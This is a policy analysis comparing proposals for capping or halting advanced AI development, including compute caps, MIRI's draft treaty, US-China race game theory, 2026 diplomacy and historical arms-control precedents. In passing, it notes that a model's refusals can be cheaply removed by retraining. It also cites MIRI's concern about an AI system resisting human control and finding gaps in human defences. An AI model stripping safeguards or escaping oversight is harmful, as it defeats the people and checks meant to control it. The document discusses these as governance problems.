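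The lag may be longer for the capabilities that matter most. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compares models on cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on tests whose questions are private. None of these comparisons include the stronger models that the laboratories haven't released.

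Even so, open-weight models are now useful agents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. According to 凤凰网, both models solved 69% of the tasks in a software test that gave every model the same scaffold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, helps developers who are behind keep up. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much computation to train. Aguirre's accounting rules would count the teacher's computation too, but they would be difficult to enforce. An inspector would have to find out where the training text came from, and a developer could buy the answers through thousands of ordinary customer accounts.

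If the leading companies stopped at a cap and open-weight developers kept their present pace, freely available models would match the best legal closed models within a few months. Legislators should therefore assume that any model that is legal to train and publish will soon be available to people no regulator supervises.

### Falling caps and limits on release

The proposals' first defence is to treat open-weight models like any others. Aguirre's caps and risk tiers, ControlAI's training licence and MIRI's training ban depend on how much computation is used or what a system can do, so a developer can't escape them by publishing the weights.

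Aguirre's licences would in practice ban developers from publishing the weights of the strongest models. A developer would need a safety case that still held after strangers had retrained the model and built new scaffolds around it, and probably no developer could make one for a highly capable general model. A regulator could still allow the developer to offer the same model on its own servers. Congress and the White House don't seem ready for such restrictions. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would also have had no direct effect on Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish stronger models than their American rivals do.

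To deal with cheaper training, Aguirre proposes a cap that an international agency can lower. Lowering it would offset the cheaper training, but the cap would gradually reach models that nobody considers dangerous. A cap of $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP would still allow AlphaFold, but one of $10^{22}$ FLOP might prohibit many specialised models in medicine or robotics, unless the agency granted exceptions. A lower cap also would not affect models already published under the higher one. MIRI's draft limits how much anyone may retrain those models, but as the calculation above shows, removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the limit allows.

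### The research MIRI would stop

Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on computation can't last unless AI methods also stop improving. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but propose them for three reasons. The steady threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make ever smaller clusters dangerous. Sudden advances could do the same with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Finally, somebody might find a different way to build AI that needs far less hardware.

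Their draft would restrict four kinds of work.

| Restricted research | Why |
|---|---|
| Training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train | It raises what a developer can do below the cap |
| Methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the thresholds | It would let people train outside monitored data centres |
| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | New factories could produce chips that nobody tracks |
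| Faster or more efficient AI chips | A secret data centre would need less electricity and be harder to find |

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted project as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they made it available for review. Nobody could carry out banned work, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could revise the categories as the field changed, and might add other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

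Research on particular applications would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The draft names medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Besides the interviews and employment checks described earlier, American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from banned ones. Governments might start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to keep legal jobs, and could pay specialists to work on something else.

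The boundary between applications and general methods could be very hard to police. In 2017, Google researchers first presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. That looks like an application, and an official reading their proposal could reasonably have approved it. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but by the time a team recognised such a discovery, its members would already know how it worked.

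A ban that reached only new algorithms would also miss most of the problem if Patel and Han are right that most gains in pretraining efficiency have come from better data. The draft's wording, "methods for training", could cover techniques for filtering text. It less clearly covers assembling a better collection of medical or programming texts, which developers of permitted narrow systems would also do.

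The estimate of how many people could do the research may also be losing relevance. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI systems of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, so controlling training was enough. They warned that if AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to monitor what existing models do. Agents now do much of the software work at the leading laboratories, and open-weight agents are only months behind. A small group could run such agents on hardware it already owned, and interviews with former OpenAI employees would not reveal it.

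### Prepare for the spread instead?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that non-proliferation is brittle. As training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, more people have to obey the restriction, and a few who don't can defeat it. They also argue that limiting AI to a handful of licensed companies would leave society more exposed if one of those companies failed. They would instead build resilience, which means making harm less likely and easier to recover from, whoever has the models. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

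Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, are cheap to launch and hard to defend against. In cybersecurity, defenders might eventually secure all critical systems, but attackers could have capable AI before then. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for.

If closed models reach a given hacking ability six or seven months before open-weight ones, defenders with early access have about that long to find and repair the flaws those models can exploit. A large software company might manage that, but a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment probably wouldn't, and no country could build up protection against a new pathogen in that time. MIRI's reply is therefore fairly convincing for the worst kinds of misuse, but it doesn't show that a leaky restriction would work. Governments would need better defences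 even under a treaty, since the treaty would leave today's published models in use.

Resilience is much less useful against the danger that most concerns MIRI, which is an AI system that resists human control and is better than people at finding gaps in human defences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is a realistic prospect, so the choice between restriction and resilience depends partly on whether they are right, which data on open models cannot settle.

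## How would an international halt be brought in?

A country that stopped alone would probably soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. All the plans therefore aim for an international agreement, but they propose different first steps.

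### Four sequences

| Plan | First stage | Next stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Phase 0: countries ban the most dangerous kinds of AI and license large training runs | Phase 1: international institutions keep the bans from collapsing | Phase 2: researchers develop a science of controllable AI |
| Aguirre | The US pauses training runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP | The US brings in licensing, then negotiates with China and others | An international agency oversees the caps |
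| MIRI draft | Governments share information and build confidence | A coalition led by the US and China adds restrictions as political will grows | Members halt training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and research toward superintelligence |
| Plan A | The US proposes joint control of AI chips and China accepts | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together | Development pauses at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence follows around 2040 |

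ControlAI wants countries to adopt its Phase 0 measures immediately. It expects the measures, if carried out correctly, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. That would require every country with a serious developer to adopt them. Phase 1 is meant to stop rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, from undoing the national laws. It would add an international commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal.

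Aguirre also starts with domestic measures, because he thinks governments can bring in oversight and liability while they negotiate. His pause would cover American companies, as well as foreign ones that do business in the US or use American chips. The US would urge other countries to pause too and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused.

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign their treaty. They propose stages so that governments can take less demanding steps first. But they warn that delay would make the treaty harder to enforce, because chips would spread and states might build secret data centres. Governments would therefore have to complete the stages faster than the technology advances, although arms control has rarely progressed quickly.

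Plan A, published in July 2026, would slow development under supervision instead of banning it. Axios' *First look* quotes its recommendation of a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. In the scenario, China accepts because it shares American worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The forecasters tried to make China's behaviour realistic but, as Astral Codex Ten explains, assumed that the American government would make good decisions. The scenario therefore gives reason to think that China might accept such an offer, but much less reason to expect an American president to make one.

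### Members, outsiders and violators

| Plan | What stays legal as the plan comes in | Countries outside | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | AI outside the four bans, with licences for larger training runs | Encouraged to join in Phase 1 | National penalties, and later the tribunal |
| Aguirre | Everything below the cap at first, then only what the licensing rules allow | Export controls on advanced chips | National enforcement, and later chips that need permission to run |
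| MIRI draft | Existing models, and new ones within the limits | No access to AI chips or the means of making them | Diplomacy and sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Plan A | General AI up to the shared ceiling, in monitored data centres | Observers that follow the rules and share the benefits | Early detection, so that the other country can respond |

MIRI's draft gives the US and China far more power than any other member. As the first members of the Executive Council, they would pay for the treaty's technical body, and either could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful countries to demand seats on the council, but they keep it small at first because a treaty that many governments must agree to amend would adapt too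 slowly.

Taiwan is a difficult case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear materials.

Countries outside the agreement could not own or operate unsupervised AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Members would have to help stop dangerous projects in those countries, or at least not obstruct others who tried. They wouldn't have to prove a developer's intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised work above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

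The draft treaty provides a process for settling disputes and would have countries begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The most drastic measures, called "Protective Actions", are a last resort and could include cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. Scher and colleagues defend these measures by arguing that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

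Sanctions might work against a country that was slowly assembling a cluster. They would probably be too slow if a government expelled the inspectors and took over data centres it already had. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass MIRI's training limit in about three hours. Passing the limit wouldn't by itself produce a superintelligence, so other countries would have longer than three hours to react, but nobody knows how much longer. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness so that people can keep using existing AI. If countries instead destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

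### The race as a game

A simple game in which each country either stops or races shows why it is hard to get both to stop. Suppose a country racing alone gains an advantage worth $G=100$, and the country that stopped loses $L=100$. If either races, there is a probability $p$ of a catastrophe in which each country loses $C=1{,}000$. If both race, neither gains an advantage. With $p=2\%$, each country's expected loss from catastrophe is 20, and the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first.

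| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −120, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, −120 | −20, −20 |

The US and China each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −20, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop does not solve it because each side gains by breaking the promise.

If both governments instead believe that $p=20\%$, the expected cost of catastrophe rises to 200.

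| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −300, −100 |
| **US races** | −100, −300 | −200, −200 |

Now neither country wants to race if the other has stopped. This holds whenever $pC>G$, which here means a risk above 10%. But if China races anyway, the US still does better by racing, since −200 is better than −300. Fear of AI therefore makes a halt stable once it exists but doesn't bring it about. Each government also needs good evidence that the other has stopped, so verification matters even when both fear AI.

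Inspections and penalties can make up for a lack of fear. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret project in time with probability $d$, and that the violator then gains nothing and pays a penalty $S$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$(1-d)(G-pC)<dS.$$

If the risk is 2% and the penalty is 40, the inspectors would have to catch more than two thirds of such projects. A larger penalty would allow weaker inspections, but only if the violator believed others would impose it.

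The game so far treats the two countries as equals, but they are not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own supply of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The estimate compares single sites rather than national totals, but it gives American officials some reason to expect to win.

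Suppose this expectation is worth 60 to the US when both countries race. At a risk of 2%, racing is worth $60-20=40$ to the US, and a treaty is worth 0. The US would refuse to sign even if it were certain that China would comply. It would prefer the treaty only if it estimated the risk at more than 6%.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead. They rely mainly on changing beliefs about $p$, and argue that leaders who understood there was a 10% chance of human extinction would agree to stop. That seems right for leaders who accept the estimate, but experts disagree widely about the risk, and a president who wants to race can find an expert who thinks it is low.

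Plan A relies more on changing the payoffs. Companies would keep improving and selling AI, and people everywhere could use it, so an agreement would be worth more than 0 to both sides. The countries would still have to stop the race from reappearing in their economies. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year while China's grows 100%. After ten years the American economy would have gained on China's by a factor of

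$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2.0}\right)^{10}\approx 9.3.$$

Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. Such growth rates are speculative, but the example shows that limiting AI capability may not keep two rivals equal.

### Pausing first, and joining later

In the game, a country that stops alone always does worse than it would by joining the race. This is the usual objection to an American pause, and the evidence for it has probably grown stronger, because the best Chinese open-weight model now trails the best public American one by only about three months.

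Aguirre would make the pause conditional. The US would lose little by adopting a short pause that it could lift, and doing so would show other governments that it was serious. This argument is more persuasive for his cap than for MIRI's, because companies could keep improving and selling any model trained with less than $10^{27}$ FLOP. The political risk is that a president who had paused for six months while China continued would find it much harder to propose a second pause.

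A country could also have reason to stop alone if a close race makes developers careless. In the game, stopping alone would be worthwhile only if the country's own participation raised the risk of catastrophe by more than $L/C$, or ten percentage points. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this argument. They agree that a halt has to include every country that could build a superintelligence.

Smaller countries have a different reason to hesitate, as they may gain too little from joining. If the treaty prevented a superintelligence, it would protect everyone, including countries that hadn't signed. A country that stayed out would get the same protection without inspectors in its data centres, and could keep using open-weight models that are already public.

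The plans therefore need to offer members benefits that outsiders can't get. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for countries that still refuse to join. In Plan A, other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the shared AI systems and part of the wealth those systems create. But they would have little say in the rules; Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

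These offers might satisfy a country with no AI industry of its own. They look less attractive to France or the United Arab Emirates, which have invested heavily in becoming AI powers and would have to accept limits set by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. That is plausible if both are determined, because a country that can't buy advanced chips or the machines to make them has few other ways to compete.

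### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence that requires no treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate the world. It might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually attack data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

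In the game, sabotage reduces the expected gain from racing alone. Its advantage over MIRI's plan is that governments only have to fear losing to each other, which they plainly do already, rather than fear AI itself.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on an escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities. But a state needs to know when a rival has gone too far, and without a treaty states have no agreed limit and no inspectors to report a violation. An intelligence agency might mistake a large deployment of existing agents for a dangerous training run. Deterrence also seems to work better against a rival that is pulling ahead than against two rivals advancing at the same speed, who could both reach superintelligence.

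MIRI's draft uses some of the same logic. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known places partly because other countries could then disable them, and they think that risk would discourage cheating. But under the draft, members would already have agreed on what was forbidden, and inspectors could clear up many false alarms before anyone attacked.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a halt. At the UN on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the US nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

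Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese one, which refers to an "AI" dialogue. The terms differ because Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence". A treaty to ban superintelligence will have to define the word carefully, because the White House's usage includes chatbots.

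Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A licensing system would also have to settle these questions. But in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

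The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a more definite agreement that a human should be involved in any major military action. Like a tool-only policy, this would limit AI's autonomy, but only in one field, and it wouldn't restrict what companies build. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

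China's stated position is friendlier to international rules. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate on security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). A government could support all of this and still build the most powerful AI it could, if it believed it would stay in control. Xi's position also matches the game's prediction for the country that is behind, since China would lose less than the US would under common rules.

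Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. In the game, such restrictions give China more reason to want an agreement, but they also raise American hopes of winning without one.

Other governments have tried to start without the US and China. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that in September UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. In November he called for countries to develop one within a year. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but neither the US nor China did. The Next Web reported that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no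 common limits on risk.

The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the confidence-building measures at the start of MIRI's sequence. They don't yet commit either country to counting its chips or limiting training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

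## Have states banned one form of a technology and kept the rest before?

Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. In the six cases below, governments banned one form of a technology and allowed the rest, with very mixed success.

| Case | Prohibited | Still legal | Where the line falls | Who checks | Has it held? |
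|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1968) | Weapons, except in five countries | Reactors and fuel production | Purpose | International inspectors | Mostly, but four more countries have the bomb |
| Chemical (1993) | Weapons | The chemical industry | Purpose, plus lists of chemicals | International inspectors | Mostly, but Syria broke it |
| Biological (1972) | Weapons | Medicine and research | Purpose | Nobody | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
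| Blinding lasers (1995) | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Rangefinders, dazzlers | Designed effect | Each country's intelligence services | Apparently |
| Cloned or gene-edited babies (national laws) | Pregnancies | Embryo research, gene therapy | Transfer to the womb | Medical regulators and other scientists | No known clones, but three edited children |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals (1987) | Most production and use | Substitutes and exempt uses | Listed chemicals, by weight | National reports and air samples | Yes, after one large breach |

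### Numbers, lists and purposes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for all members except the five countries that already had them. As Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), it lets the others produce nuclear fuel as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the plants. The treaty sets no limit on how far they can enrich uranium, although most power reactors need only 3% to 5% uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction, and bombs need about 90%. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%.

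This permission takes a country most of the way to a bomb. Engineers calculate the work of enriching uranium as

$$P\,V(x_P)+W\,V(x_W)-F\,V(x_F),\qquad V(x)=(2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of feed, product and waste, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3% and the plant recycles what is left over from later stages, a country that has reached 5% has done about 78% of the work needed for 90%. At 20% it has done 92%, and at 60% about 98%. A capable general AI model is in a similar position under a tool-only rule, because anyone who wants an illegal agent can start from it.

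Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that suits that purpose. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, which determine how closely inspectors monitor them. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is on the loosest list because manufacturers use it to make plastics. A plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit plants that produce more than 200 tonnes.

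The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban based on purpose and its lists of specific chemicals have both proved useful. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent that was on none of the lists. The ban still covered the agent because of its purpose, and members added it to the strictest list the following year. Aguirre's policy similarly combines a broad test for dangerous systems with a numerical cap that inspectors can check.

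The other three lines are easier to apply. The laser protocol defines blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Many countries let researchers clone or edit embryos in the laboratory but forbid starting a pregnancy with one, which a clinic is unlikely to do by accident. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer weights each tonne of a chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country can add up its total.

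Superintelligence has no measurable threshold like the 20/200 vision standard in the ban on blinding laser weapons. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI development by itself, so people may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. Developers can count training operations, but the same number of operations can produce a more capable system as methods improve, whereas uranium enriched to 90% is as dangerous now as it was in 1945.

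### What inspections can do

The bans on biological and chemical weapons allow a rough comparison between a treaty without inspectors and one with them. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

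Members of the chemical treaty have destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, with inspectors watching. However, Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors explain only part of the difference between the two treaties, because a secret stock of germs can be tiny and regrow from a sample. A large AI training run needs a building full of chips, as a chemical arsenal needs factories, but the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy, much as germs can be regrown.

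*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, says the right to demand surprise "challenge" inspections played a crucial part in making the chemical weapons treaty effective. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have thought making an accusation would be too damaging to them. The record doesn't show which explanation is right. MIRI's draft assumes that countries would use such inspections much more readily.

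Treaties with real verification are rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required it, but only two major ones outside the nuclear field since the Second World War: the chemical weapons treaty and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical systems the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI, though there are few to choose from.

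The nuclear system is under severe strain. Since June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. With a little more enrichment, that could supply about ten bombs, by the agency's yardstick of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb. The IAEA cannot now establish the stockpile's size, composition or location (EconoTimes, 2026, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*).

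The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But the IAEA is now worried about a plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared last year and has never let it inspect. Strikes have also hit Iranian nuclear facilities in a second war, which began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is a problem for MIRI's last resort, an attack on a violator's data centres, because an attack might destroy most of the chips and leave inspectors with no idea where the others had gone.

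*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, also identifies enforcement as a common criticism of proposals for an IAEA for AI. Some scholars would instead combine parts of several institutions, including the bodies that govern civil aviation and assess climate science. That might produce better advice and technical standards, but it is hard to see how it would get inspectors into a facility when they are refused entry.

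The NPT's review conferences have also ended in deadlock, over Iran in May 2026 and over other regional disputes in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The treaty's basic ban has survived these deadlocks because it needs no regular revision. A cap on AI training would need frequent revision, so similar deadlocks might make an AI treaty useless within a few years.

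Verification of the Montreal Protocol has worked best, partly because scientists can sample the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foaming agent, had been rising although official production was close to zero. Air samples showed that much of the gas came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Satellites can similarly detect a large data centre, but they can't detect a new training method.

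### Why governments agreed

The successful bans mostly covered things governments could give up without losing much. Armies that renounced blinding lasers kept the lasers they use to aim weapons. Poison gas was unreliable against troops with masks and protective suits. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened, so few need embryo editing.

Refrigerator makers needed a replacement for CFCs, and chemical companies could sell them one. The CFC industry was small enough to regulate, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply. The Montreal Protocol gave companies time to switch, exempted uses such as asthma inhalers until alternatives were ready, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

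Nuclear weapons are an exception, because many governments wanted them badly. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The AI plans, by contrast, would ask the leading powers to give up what they are racing to build. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control while it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later.

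Aguirre offers the example of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which armies could probably have produced but never did. He admits in a footnote that the armies chose this restraint themselves, and writes that "the track record isn't great" for preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. His plan therefore requires the United States and China each to decide independently against building superintelligence. A treaty would follow, to assure each that the other is keeping to its decision. On this reading, the precedents give reasonable support for an agreement between governments that already want to stop, but very little for stopping a government that doesn't.

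Maas is somewhat more hopeful about voluntary restraint. He thinks people underestimate how often it happens because they forget the weapons that governments never built. Edward Teller, for instance, planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments abandoned such projects for reasons that ranged from cost and bureaucratic quarrels to public pressure and fear of the risks. A government might therefore hold back on AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. But this also makes the history a poor guide to policy, since policymakers can't plan for some of these causes, such as bureaucratic quarrels.

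Maas doesn't expect AI to be an easy case. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that took many years, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing useful along the way, but AI companies can sell each new model. Aguirre says they are pursuing a significant share of the world's economic output, which he puts at $100 trillion a year. No company stood to earn anything comparable from blinding lasers or CFCs.

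### Which precedent AI resembles

Vaynman and Volpe offer the most systematic way to compare AI with earlier technologies. They studied 29 cases covering 24 military technologies, some in more than one period. For each case, they asked how easily an outsider can tell the military form from the civilian one, and how widely armies and industries use the technology. Inspectors need a closer look when the two forms are hard to tell apart, but a closer look exposes unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

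| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military form easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and lasers: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military form hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites: no agreements. Modern biology: an agreement without verification |

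They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. The AI's purpose would be hidden in its code, and governments would refuse to reveal it because the same methods would serve so many other military and commercial products. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civil nuclear technology, but not about the rest of their armed forces, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about other military equipment, such as tanks.

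This is a serious objection to a treaty on AI, though it applies less directly to these plans than to a ban on military AI. A cap on training would bind armies and companies alike, so inspectors would need to establish how large a training run was, but not whom it was for. Because few companies make the chips, this would be easier than policing cyber weapons, which can be written on a laptop.

The cap would do less to resolve concerns about secrecy. A large data centre might hold a bank's records, an army's plans and a company's unreleased models. The chemical treaty is the best evidence that governments can manage this problem, because chemical companies also feared for their trade secrets and negotiators satisfied them by limiting what inspectors could see. But an inspector can test a sample for nerve agent without learning how a factory makes its profitable products, whereas confirming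 that a model is only a tool may require examining the training methods that the company most wants to hide.

A technology can also move out of the dead zone or into it. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because both countries launched satellites and warheads with the same rockets from the same sites. By the 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two governments reached agreements. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they took on more civilian and military jobs. It became harder to tell a weapon from a repair craft, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much. The self-reporting chips that Aguirre proposes might help move AI out of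 the dead zone, as happened with missiles.

For technologies that stay in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on what states do with them instead of limits on what states may build. Other countries can often see the effects of an action without entering a laboratory, but they can respond only after the damage is done. That delay could be tolerable for a rule that a person must approve every military strike. It would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence if the ban's supporters are right that nobody could recover from a single violation.

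## What dangers would powerful tools still pose?

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the disasters that passive tools might cause. Aguirre asks whether people can manage powerful tools and answers with "a clear...maybe". He later settles on "probably", provided the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of March 2025. His cap on computation wouldn't hold them at that level, because training methods keep improving.

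He lists misuse, impersonation, job loss and manipulation as the main dangers. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today could in theory hire a team of chemists, but would have to find the money and the chemists, then persuade them to commit a serious crime. A capable and obedient AI would remove much of that difficulty, even if it only gave advice.

### Help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2025 that tested how much such advice helps. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual filters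 for dangerous questions.

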